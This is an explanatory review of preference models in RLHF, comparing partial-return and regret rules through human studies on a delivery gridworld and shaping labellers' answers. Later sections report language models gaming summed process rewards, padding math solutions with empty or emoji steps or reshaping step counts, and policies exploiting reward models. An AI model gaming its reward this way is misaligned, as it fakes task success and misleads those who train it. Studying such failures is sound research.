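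Knox and colleagues also tested directly what people were responding to, since a lower loss does not show this. In deterministic environments, negated regret is the partial return plus the change in state value from the start of the segment to its end. The researchers examined two groups of pairs, one in which the first segment's partial return was lower by exactly 1 and one in which it was lower by exactly 2. Within each group, the change in state value would not affect the choices of someone who only added up rewards. But the rank correlation between that change and people's choices was at least 0.3 in both groups (p < 0.0001), so people did take account of where a segment started and ended.

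The weighted mix in the table gives separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. Partial return and regret are both special cases of it:

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to the answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's end state nearly the full weight that regret assigns to it, but gave its start state only about half, so they only partly allowed for how good its starting position had been. Allowing for a constant chance that people answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not reduce the loss for any of the rules.

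### Rewards learned from the same answers

In the second half of the study, the learning program no longer had access to the true reward. The researchers split the 1,812 preferences at random into equal sets, used each rule to learn a reward from each set, and scored the resulting policies as in the simulations, where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal driving.

| Preferences per set | Number of sets | Near-optimal policies (above 0.9) | p-value for the difference in return |
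|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Both rules, always | not tested |
| 906 | 2 | Both rules, always | not tested |
| 362 | 5 | Both rules, always | 0.043 |
| 181 | 10 | Both rules, always | 0.028 |
| 91 | 20 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 36 | 50 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 18 | 100 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

Regret's advantage was clearest with small datasets. With 181 or more preferences, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. Regret still led to the higher return on all of these larger datasets except three of the ten with 181 preferences, but the difference hardly matters when both are near-optimal.

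The advantage was also less certain on new maps. One reason to learn a reward instead of just copying good behaviour is to use it in new situations, so Knox and colleagues tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward. With 91 or 362 preferences, rewards learned with partial return failed to produce near-optimal driving about twice as often as those learned with regret. At four of the seven dataset sizes, the two performed similarly, and no difference in average return was statistically significant (p > 0.2).

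### The second round of data

Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. Using the first 1,437 preferences they gathered, about 79% of the final dataset, the regret model learned a reward whose policy scored 0.999. The policy from the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

In every first-round pair, both segments contained the same number of moves before the episode ended, so under the partial return model these pairs could not rule out a reward for every extra move. A score of −12.7 is consistent with a van that keeps driving and never makes its delivery.

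The researchers then collected two new kinds of pair. In one kind, only one of the segments reached the end of the episode. In the other, both did, but after different numbers of moves. When the researchers took only the second kind out of the full dataset, partial return went back to −12.7 and regret stayed at 0.999. A few hundred answers at most therefore made the difference between useless and near-optimal driving. (The paper counts 311 preferences from the second round, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unexplained.)

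This gives partial return an advantage in the main comparison. It also shows that the choice of clips can matter more than the choice of rule, since one well-chosen type of clip comparison nearly closed the gap.

### Better fit or more information

The regret model could have produced better policies for two reasons. It describes people's choices more accurately, so fewer of them lead to wrong inferences about the reward. It is also more informative, as the simulations showed. Both advantages were present in the human study, and its design does not separate their contributions.

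Poor fit to human choices is not needed to explain why partial return failed in the first round. The pairs lacked the necessary information, so partial return could have failed in the same way even if all the subjects had chosen by it. The second round largely removed this problem, and either poor fit or missing information could explain the smaller gap that remained.

The weighted mix predicted people's answers best, yet regret matched or beat it at learning rewards for every dataset size. This is weak evidence that a better fit to human choices does not guarantee a better learned reward. But the mix is also more flexible, which could have made the reward harder to learn. A cleaner test would use people who choose by partial return, because the rule that fits their choices better would then be the less informative one.

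The study was also narrow, with one map, three-move segments, no chance events and a learned reward that was a weighted sum of six known features. The researchers gave the subjects a reward to pursue, whereas people who label a real system's behaviour have their own goals, which may be vaguer and may differ between people. The instructions may also have favoured the regret model, because subjects told to maximise the van's financial outcome had a reason to think ahead to the delivery. Knox and colleagues expect both training and interface design to influence how people choose.

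### Judging decisions or outcomes

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) still describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models. Most alternatives keep the logistic form but change what the chooser is assumed to think about the rest of the episode.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define the change in expected return as

change in expected return = (partial return + value of end state) − value of start state.

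This equals negated regret when outcomes don't depend on chance, but otherwise the two differ because the change in expected return also includes luck. In the earlier gamble, the prize is 11, the penalty is −10, and the alternative is a safe action worth 0. The gamble is the best action, so the start state is worth the gamble's expected return, 0.5.

| What happens | Negated regret | Change in expected return |
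|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 0 | 10.5 |
| Play safe | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | −10.5 |

Someone who chooses by regret prefers a gamble that lost to playing safe, while someone who chooses by change in expected return has the opposite preference. The delivery task had no chance events, so the 1,812 preferences support both rules equally. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

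### What people expect after the clip ends

Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return leaves out the start value and allows the chooser's estimate of the end value to be wrong. Their evidence that people choose this way is indirect. They cite Christiano and colleagues' observation that rewards learned under partial return also reflected rewards people expected later, which suggests that people had looked beyond the end of the clip.

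The delivery study tested the special case in which the estimated end values are correct. This rule gives the start value, partial return and end value weights of 0, 1 and 1. Regret learned rewards as well as this rule or better at every dataset size. But the start weight fitted to people's choices was −0.53, almost exactly halfway between this rule's 0 and regret's −1. Only pairs of segments that start in different states can distinguish the two rules, because the start value cancels when both segments start in the same state.

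Marklund and Van Roy also argue that their rule, bootstrapped return, is safer to assume when the developer does not know how people choose. A program that assumes it can also learn from people who choose by partial return, whereas one that assumes regret may learn a bad policy. In their example, an agent in a good state can stay, for a slightly negative reward, or leave, for a reward of 0. Leaving takes it to a bad state, where every action has a reward of −1. Someone who compares single moves by partial return prefers leaving because its immediate reward is higher. A program that assumes regret infers that leaving is the better decision, so its policy leaves the good state.

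*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people both imagine how a segment is likely to continue and compare it with the best alternative. In its example, people may prefer a segment with no reward because they expect it to end well. This example supports any rule that includes the end state, so it does not favour regret over bootstrapped return.

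Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a preference model that requires less knowledge from the chooser than the regret model does. It scores a segment by adding the discounted rewards before the last move to a discounted estimate of that move's value if the policy shown in the segment continues. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. They argue that people may not know the best policy for a complex task but can extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching.

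Under this rule, the length of the segments involves a trade-off. Suppose people can watch N steps in total, in segments of length L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating the policy's value from the segments is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν,

where γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest possible error in the chooser's forecast. Longer segments reduce the second term, because the forecast concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. They increase the first term, because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length grew with the number of steps available for labelling, as the formula predicts.

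Their algorithm, also called SP3O, trains a policy directly from comparisons without a reward model. In three simulated robot tasks, it beat the three competing methods at the longest time horizon with at least one of the segment lengths tried. These results support the algorithm, but they do not show that people choose by the proposed rule, because a program produced all the labels. In the robot tasks, the program calculated the "forecast" from what happened later in the same run. In a test on a language model, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence in isolation, so the labels included no forecast.

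### Comparing whole episodes

A developer can also avoid much of the problem by asking for preferences between whole episodes, for which the rules largely agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) simulates labels this way and cites the delivery study as the reason. But each label then covers many more decisions. In the paper's simulation of pandemic policy, one episode has 192 steps, and a preference between two episodes gives little information about which steps made one better.

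## Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

The delivery study left open whether regret led to better rewards because it described people's choices better or because regret labels are more informative. Comparing two preference models on the same answers cannot easily settle this, because switching models also changes what can be learned from the labels and how the program fits the reward. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the preference model and the learning program fixed and changed how people answered. If answers that follow the model more closely lead to a better reward, the improvement must come from the answers.

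The researchers used the delivery map again and taught every subject the map's reward. They did not give that reward to the learning program, but used it to measure conformance, the share of answers that match the rule's noise-free prediction. They also computed the cross-entropy loss of the answers under the logistic version of each rule.

### Three interventions

In the first intervention, Mechanical Turk workers saw numbers on the screen while comparing clips. One group saw each clip's score, which is its partial return. Another group saw each clip's "opportunity cost", which is its regret, and the two totals used to calculate it. A control group saw only the clips. The researchers asked all three groups "Which shows better behavior?" and did not tell anyone to use the numbers. Calculating these numbers requires the true reward, so this intervention could not work in practice. The researchers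 used it to find out how much people's answers can change at all.

The second intervention taught subjects to calculate the statistic. They practised on three clips with feedback, then compared three sets of six pairs, with a worked example after the first set and feedback on the other two. Before the last set, the researchers also told them which reasons for choosing to avoid. Subjects learning partial return, for instance, were told not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later. In the main task, the researchers asked these subjects about the statistic directly, as in "which path has the highest score so far?", but asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of the lesson and the new question.

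The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the end state. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, so this score ranks them as regret does. The change in expected return also gives this ranking, as does Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return when the chooser's estimates are correct, so the experiment can't distinguish between the three rules.

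The third intervention changed only the question. The researchers proposed several wordings and voted to use "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The paper's 2026 revision adds two follow-ups. In one, subjects took the lesson on the delivery map and then compared clips of a spaceship on a new grid with different rewards. In the other, the delivery map had tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. The tunnels made outcomes partly random, so regret and the change in expected return were no longer the same. The question meant to encourage subjects to choose by the change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

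The table compares each group with its controls. The p-values are for the difference in conformance, and the last column compares how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (target / control) | Conformance (control → target) | p-value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | < 0.001 | Better |
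| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | < 0.001 | Better |
| Lesson | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 0.001 | Poor |
| Lesson | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | 0.003 | Better |
| Lesson, new grid | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 0.049 | Better |
| Lesson, new grid | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | 0.94 | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 0.016 | Better |
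| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | 0.71 | Better |
| Question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | not significant | Better |
| Question, tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | not significant | Mixed |

### How far the answers moved

The numbers on the screen and the lesson on the delivery map clearly changed people's answers, and the loss fell significantly for both partial return and regret (p < 0.01). Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. The question about decision-making lowered the loss under regret slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.685), and conformance to regret fell a little.

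One reason may be that people already leaned towards regret. In every control group on maps without tunnels, more answers matched regret than partial return, so there was less room to move people further.

These p-values probably overstate the certainty of the results. The tests count each answer as a separate observation, but in the lesson and question experiments each person gave about 50 answers, and each group had only nine or ten people. Two or three people with unusual habits could shift a result.

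As in the earlier delivery study, the researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the task. In the lesson experiment on the delivery map, they excluded 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the first question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60. Because they excluded people after the intervention, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the intervention they received. For the experiment with numbers on the screen, a data management error destroyed the records of how many people they had excluded.

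An intervention might also raise conformance just by teaching people the reward more thoroughly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a group that understood the reward better should have the lowest loss under both rules. In the three main experiments, each group instead had the lowest loss under the rule it was meant to follow. Their argument does not rule out this explanation for the tunnel experiment, where the group that was asked which path it would prefer to start with had the lowest loss under both rules. That question also unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret.

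### The lesson on a new grid

A lesson is more useful if people can apply it to a task whose reward the developer doesn't know. The spaceship experiment tested whether the rule carried over to a new task. Reaching Earth gave +50, as reaching the destination had on the delivery map, but an ordinary move now gave −5 and an asteroid field −15. Subjects still learned these rewards before comparing any clips, so the experiment didn't test whether they could apply the rule to goals of their own.

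Partial return carried over well, but regret did not, and the loss under regret was slightly higher than in the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task tired people. In a survey afterwards, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial return group (an average of 2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated their own ability to work out the statistic lower (4.6 against 6.0). Both differences were significant (p < 0.05).

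People's lower confidence in their own calculations fits the failure better than tiredness does. Tiredness is plausible, but 1 on that scale meant "very easy", so an average of 2.4 doesn't suggest exhaustion. The control group's conformance to regret was also 72.9% already, close to the roughly 75% that people reached on the delivery map after seeing each clip's regret on the screen or taking the lesson. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already lean towards regret without calculating anything.

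### When closer conformance did not help

The researchers split each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each set, and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal. They repeated the split ten times but did not test the differences for significance, so the last column of the table is based on reading the curves.

Most of the curves show better results with the intervention, but conformance and reward quality did not always improve together. The lesson in partial return raised conformance by 22 percentage points, yet the program often failed to learn a good reward from the answers. After the lesson in regret, the learned rewards were better than the control group's, even though the lesson had no measurable effect on conformance on the new grid. This second result may be due to chance, or the answers may have improved in a way that average conformance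 does not measure.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the partial return failure to the choice of clips. Only 72 of the 500 pairs combined a full three-move clip with one that ended early, and without enough such pairs partial return can't rule out a constant added to every reward. To test this, they gave each group's dataset 50 more pairs in which one clip reached the destination early and the other did not end, and labelled them by applying the partial return rule to the true reward. The program then learned good rewards more often from every group's answers and at every training set size. This supports their explanation, but a developer could not make the same repair because it requires the true reward.

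In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported that, with the larger training sets, the program that assumed partial return did better with answers from people trained in regret than with answers from people trained in partial return. Training people to follow a rule affects both how well the rule fits their answers and how informative those answers are. For partial return, the loss of information can outweigh the better fit.

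The choice of clips also complicates the first experiment. As in the earlier delivery study, the researchers collected a second round of pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs made up about 46% of the partial return group's data, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. The researchers later cut the datasets to the same size at random, which would leave these shares roughly unchanged. Because partial return depends on such pairs, they may explain some of the partial return group's improvement over the control group.

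The lesson in regret on the delivery map is therefore the cleanest positive result. Both groups labelled the same 500 pairs, conformance rose from 68.8% to 75.4%, and the learned rewards improved. This is good evidence that closer conformance can help when the rule is informative, though it comes from twenty people on one small map.

### Whether it is legitimate to shape the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they try to change only how people use their reward to answer, not the reward itself. They are answering the concern that training people to give answers that suit the program may defeat the purpose of asking them, which is to find out what they want. Someone who wants the van to make money can say which clip earned more so far or which contains better decisions, and their goal is the same in both cases. The program only has to interpret their answer according to the question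 they answered.

In these experiments the reply is sound, because the subjects had all learned the same reward and had passed a test on it. But they did not always agree that the path the rule picked was the better one. When asked how often they agreed, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 and people trained in regret averaged 6.3. A person can correctly report which clip has the higher score so far without thinking that clip is better. Such answers do no harm if the program treats them as reports about the score, but they would mislead anyone who read the dataset as a record of what people prefer.

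Leaving people alone is not neutral either, because their answers may reflect more than the reward even when nobody tries to shape them. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people's beliefs about what the agent can do play a key role in the preferences they give. Developers of language models already tell people what to judge. The labelling guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, instruct people who rate helpfulness to ignore safety and moral responsibility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the effects of the interface and of repeatedly labelling the same kind of data among the field's open questions. The control question "Which path do you prefer?" also leaves people to choose their own standard, and different people may choose different ones.

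The reply is weaker when nobody has given the subjects a reward, because it assumes that they already have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference before someone asks, and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. They searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests, differing mainly in wording, for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

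Careless mistakes could produce some of these differences, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the differences persist among people who pass attention checks. The less consistent half of the raters in one dataset also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results come from numerical ratings rather than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and their argument applies mainly to contested judgements about values.

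For such judgements, a question can supply part of the goal it is meant to measure. Suppose a teacher comparing two tutoring sessions has not decided how much a quick correct answer matters relative to a pupil's later independence. If the question is about immediate outcomes, the teacher may start favouring quick answers consistently. The partial return model would then describe the labels well, and the program could learn a reward that fits them closely, but the reward's emphasis on speed would come from the person who wrote the question.

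The developer also could not detect this by measuring conformance as the delivery experiments did, because that calculation needs the true reward. A better fit between the answers and the assumed rule would not show whether people had expressed their goals more clearly or had adopted simpler ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions and rewording others to see whether people's judgements stay the same. This can reveal an unstable preference, but it cannot detect a standard that people took from their instructions and apply consistently.

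Outsiders would need to know what instructions were given to the people choosing between responses. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a form of survey design and examine OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate it properly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate datasets of shaped answers under different questions and learning from them together, which avoids having to choose one rule for everyone. With both partial return and regret labels, for example, a program could learn that winning a lottery is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision, provided it is told which question produced each answer.

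## Regret-based preferences read as if they were about summed reward

A program that assumes the wrong preference model may treat people's judgements about decisions as statements about summed reward. Most programs run this risk because they assume partial return, while the delivery study suggests that people lean towards regret. In a 2023 paper, revised for AAAI in 2024, Knox and colleagues generate labels from regret, learn from them under partial return, and examine what goes wrong. They wanted to know why partial return works well in practice although it describes people poorly.

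### The program learns an advantage

Both rules give each move in a segment a number, add the numbers up and compare the totals:

P(first preferred) = logistic(Σ g over the first segment − Σ g over the second).

The function g stands for the move's reward under partial return and its optimal advantage under regret, but it is fitted the same way in both cases. With enough regret-based labels, g therefore approaches the optimal advantage, up to a constant that cannot be determined from comparisons between segments of equal length. The developer's mistake is to then treat g as a reward and train a policy to maximise its sum.

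A developer who knew that the labels came from regret could skip this training. The best action in a state is the one with the highest advantage, so the policy can just pick the action with the highest learned value. Knox and colleagues compare this greedy use of the learned function with its use as a reward. Both start from the same function, so any difference in performance comes from misreading it as a reward, not from the labels or the fit.

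### Why the exact advantage works as a reward

Suppose first that the program has learned the optimal advantage exactly. In the seven-by-seven gridworld, the robot would then earn 0 for a step towards the goal, −2 for a step away and −1 for bumping into the wall, instead of −1 for every move. Knox and colleagues prove that replacing the reward with the optimal advantage preserves the optimal policies.

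1. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0, and no action has a positive one.
2. If the advantages serve as rewards, no policy can earn a return above 0 from any state.
3. A policy that always takes a best action earns exactly 0, so the optimal value of every state is 0.
4. The value of an action is its own reward plus the value of the state that follows, which is 0. The actions in each state therefore rank by their advantages, and the best ones are the same as under the true reward.

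The discount factor makes no difference here, because a future worth 0 is still worth 0 after discounting. The proof counts a policy as optimal if it always takes an action of the highest value. This allows one odd case in a task without discounting or chance. If the true rewards around a loop add up to exactly 0, every move in the loop can have an advantage of 0, so a robot could go round it for ever and still count as optimal.

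The advantage is also easier to learn from than the true reward. A robot that gets −1 for every move has to reach the goal, usually many times, before it can tell good moves from bad ones. With the advantage as its reward, it can tell from the reward for a single move. Knox and colleagues connect this to reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a developer can give every state a number and add the change in that number to the reward for each move without changing the optimal policies. They identified the state's optimal value as an especially good number to use, and using it makes the shaped reward equal to the optimal advantage.

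To test the effect on learning speed, Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, on 100 delivery maps. It learned fastest from the exact advantage, more slowly from an advantage fitted to 100,000 noiseless regret labels, and most slowly from the true reward (p < 0.00003 for each difference). The set-up somewhat favoured the advantage, because the researchers had tuned the algorithm on fitted advantages and its estimates started at 0, which is already correct for every optimal action when the exact advantage is the reward. Acting greedily on the fitted advantage did better than all three, because it needs no trial and error.

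### A loop that pays

A fitted advantage contains errors, so its highest value in a state may not be 0. If the highest value is 0 in every state, the proof still applies, and acting greedily on the fitted advantage leads to the same policy as using it as a reward. Knox and colleagues checked this on 90 small gridworlds by shifting the learned values in each state until the highest was 0, and found no difference between the two uses. They advise against this shift in practice because it could change the optimal policies if the labels came from partial return, and a developer who is sure the labels came from regret can act greedily on the learned values without it.

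Trouble starts when the highest values drift away from 0 in a task that can end. Suppose a robot stands next to the goal and every move costs 0.075. Going to the goal is optimal. Stepping away wastes two moves, one to leave and one to return. The program learns all the advantages correctly except that it adds 0.10 to each:

| Move | Exact advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal | 0 | +0.10 |
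| Away from the goal | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Back again | 0 | +0.10 |

A greedy robot goes straight to the goal, because the goal move's value of +0.10 is higher than the −0.05 for stepping away. A robot that maximises the sum of these values gets 0.10 by finishing at once. Each lap of stepping away and back adds 0.05 and returns it to where it started, so it gets 0.20 by doing two laps before finishing and 5.10 by doing a hundred. It therefore circles for ever, although the goal move has the highest value in its state.

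This does not happen with the exact advantages. Around a loop without chance events, the start and end values cancel, so the advantages add up to the true rewards, here −0.15 for two moves. The added constant counts once per move, so it outweighs everything else if the robot stays in the loop long enough. Discounting weakens the effect, but a mild discount does not stop the robot from circling. With a discount factor of 0.999, which Knox and colleagues used in their calculations, circling is worth about 25. With a factor of 0.8, it is worth about 0.08, and the robot finishes.

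Errors in the other direction make an agent end the episode too early. For example, a guard robot should patrol indefinitely, but the learned value is −0.02 for each move on patrol and −3 for leaving through a door that ends the episode. A robot that always picks the move with the highest learned value stays on patrol, but one that maximises the sum of these values leaves, because the small losses would eventually add up to more than 3.

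Knox and colleagues turn this into a prediction based on the highest total that any loop has under the learned values. If it is positive, a policy that maximises the sum will avoid ending the episode. If it is negative, the policy will end the episode. Whether that does harm depends on the task:

| Highest loop total | Ending is right | Going on is right |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy use as good or better | Use as a reward as good or better |
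| Negative | Use as a reward as good or better | Greedy use as good or better |

(The corresponding table in the paper has the two uses the other way round, which contradicts the explanation that accompanies it.)

They tested the prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 maps of at most ten cells. A third of the maps rewarded the agent for never finishing. They varied the number of labels (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two moves) and whether the labels contained noise. The two uses performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

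This agreement is weaker evidence of predictive power than it looks, because the hypothesis came from a detailed study of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones. But the reasoning behind the hypothesis is close to a proof for tasks without chance or discounting, and the runs mainly confirm that nothing else caused large differences. They also show that the misreading was harmless 93% of the time on these maps. The researchers could not explain why a particular fit produces a positive or negative loop. A developer can look for such loops after fitting a reward, at least in a small task, but cannot predict the direction of the bias beforehand.

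### Adding moves after the end

The partial remedy, taken from the 2022 simulations, is to include segments that end early and fill their remaining steps with moves in a finished state whose reward is fixed at 0. With regret labels, this works by creating informative ties. For example, one segment might have three optimal moves in the middle of an episode, while another has one optimal move that reaches the goal, followed by two empty steps. Neither segment has any regret, so the chooser picks each half the time. If the program has added a constant c to every real move, the totals are 3c and c, which match this even split only if c is 0.

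Knox and colleagues tried this on 30 maps with three-move segments. Without the extra steps, the learned function performed poorly as a reward. With them, it did significantly better at every dataset size above the smallest, 300 pairs, whether or not the labels contained noise. The greedy use barely changed, because adding a constant to every action does not affect which one is highest. (Two captions in the paper, one for noiseless and one for noisy labels, credit the improvement to the greedy use instead, but the running text of both the paper and its appendix contradicts them.)

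The extra steps moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, and more data moved it closer still, but it did not reach 0. A small error can be enough to make a loop's total reward positive, so the extra steps reduce this risk but don't remove it. Knox and colleagues stress in the 2024 version that a bias towards or against ending is still common even with the extra steps, and they warn readers not to treat their results as a reason to trust the partial return model. In their conference poster, they describe performance without the extra steps as potentially "catastrophically poor".

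In the delivery study, people's answers were closer to regret than to partial return, so a drifting constant may also explain why the van scored −12.7. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every episode the same length.

### Summed scores in language models

Language models can exploit summed scores in the same way when they solve a problem in steps and receive a reward for each. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on mathematics with a process reward model, a network that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct so far. These estimates are positive, so every additional step increased the total. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one such solution reached a return of 146. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark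 fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Training with a reward only for correct final answers instead raised accuracy to 30.6%.

One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at 0. Most steps then get 0 and poor steps get a negative score, much as they would under an exact advantage, so padding no longer raises the total. Another remedy uses the differences between neighbouring scores, so that nearly all the scores cancel in the sum. Accuracy recovered to 30.3% with the cap, 30.7% with the differences and 31.4% with both. Most of that improvement only made up for damage from the step scores, since the reward for correct answers alone did nearly as well.

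The bias can also favour too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of subtracting an average score penalised solutions with more steps, and the model ended up writing a single, very long step. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many small steps when part of the reward was the average score per step, and put the whole solution into one step when the method divided the reward by the number of steps. These cases show that models will exploit a reward that depends on the number of steps, but not that the mismatch occurs in language models, because none of the scorers learned from regret labels.

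### Language-model training as learning an advantage

Ordinary chatbot training optimises the score of each response separately, without adding up scores over a conversation. In terms of partial return, this is a discount factor of 0, as if nothing after the current response mattered. Knox and colleagues call this assumption unjustified for systems that hold conversations. The labels provide no evidence for it either, because with one-step segments the program learns the same reward whatever the discount factor.

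Knox and colleagues propose that the score is an advantage. If people prefer the response that leaves the conversation in the best position, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response is the right policy for the whole conversation. The developer then needs no discount factor. The code and the policy stay the same, and only the interpretation changes. The argument still holds when the response is generated word by word, because they treat the complete response as a single action and word-by-word generation as a way of searching for it.

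One-step comparisons hide the mismatch for the same reason. Only differences between responses to the same prompt matter, both in the labels and in the training. The program could add 5 to every score for one prompt and subtract 5 from every score for another without changing the fit or the best response to either prompt. In the gridworld, comparing equally long segments from different places at least ties the values of different states to each other, but comparing responses to the same prompt does not tie its scores to those of other prompts. These offsets are harmless while training treats each turn separately, but if a developer started adding scores across turns, the offsets would become part of the goal. An assistant might then learn to prolong conversations or cut them short because of offsets that no label had determined.

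Knox and colleagues offer this reading as a more consistent account of existing practice, but their evidence about how people choose comes from the delivery map, not from people who rate chatbots. To judge a response by its optimal advantage, chatbot raters would have to predict how the user will reply and how an ideal assistant would continue. Assmus and colleagues' objection to the regret rule, that people may not know the best policy, applies strongly to open-ended conversation.

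There is also some evidence against it. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained on rewards for the next turn are known to favour that turn at the expense of the conversation as a whole. If the scores were exact advantages, the highest-scoring response would also be the best one for the conversation. Fitting errors could be responsible, but the simpler explanation is that people often judge only the answer in front of them.

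### Conversations with several turns

The mathematical half of the argument does not depend on how people choose. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Suppose a reward model gives the expected return of each response over the rest of the conversation, assuming the current policy continues. Any new policy that scores at least as well on average as the current one in every state also does at least as well over whole conversations. If the scores instead assume optimal behaviour afterwards, ordinary single-turn training yields an optimal policy. These scores differ from optimal advantages only by the value of the state, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

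Jiang and colleagues estimate the scores from the outcomes of logged conversations, so their method needs no preference model. They tested it on six negotiation tasks in which one language model bargained with another. The table compares their method with training that treats each turn as an independent decision. Returns are averaged over three runs on new scenarios, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn.

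| Task | Before training | Turn by turn | Long-run scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Long-run scores clearly helped with dividing objects and the project alliance, but made almost no difference in selling an item or sharing supplies. So even within negotiation, how much a developer loses by ignoring later turns depends on the task. The outcome gave these experiments a correct long-run target, but preference labels would give one only if people judged by long-run value.

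Training on whole conversations does not by itself fix a faulty score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* trained a policy in conversations with a simulated user and rewarded it with the average score of its replies. Averaging removes the incentive to add turns, because adding a constant to every score raises the average equally for long and short conversations. The policy still exploited the reward model, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

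Knox and colleagues identify two cases in which assuming regret leads to a different algorithm for developers who want to use a learned function over several turns. In the first, developers learn an actual reward, which could let the model improve from long-term outcomes. This would require something like Knox and colleagues' successor-feature method, which they expect to need substantial extension for language. In the second, developers fit an advantage function to segments that cover several turns and then use it greedily. This keeps the simplicity of current practice and avoids summing scores, but people would have to compare longer stretches of dialogue.

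### A regret objective for language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* takes a similar route, training the policy directly so that no learned reward needs to be summed. Its method, RePO, changes the definition of regret. The regret of a step is the best value achievable from that point minus the value of taking the step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would. This works out as

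regret = α · [D − log(p*(step) / p_ref(step))],

where p* is the step's probability under the optimal policy, p_ref its probability under the starting model, and α the strength of the KL penalty. D is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between the writer and the optimal policy over later steps. During training, the model being trained stands in for the optimal policy.

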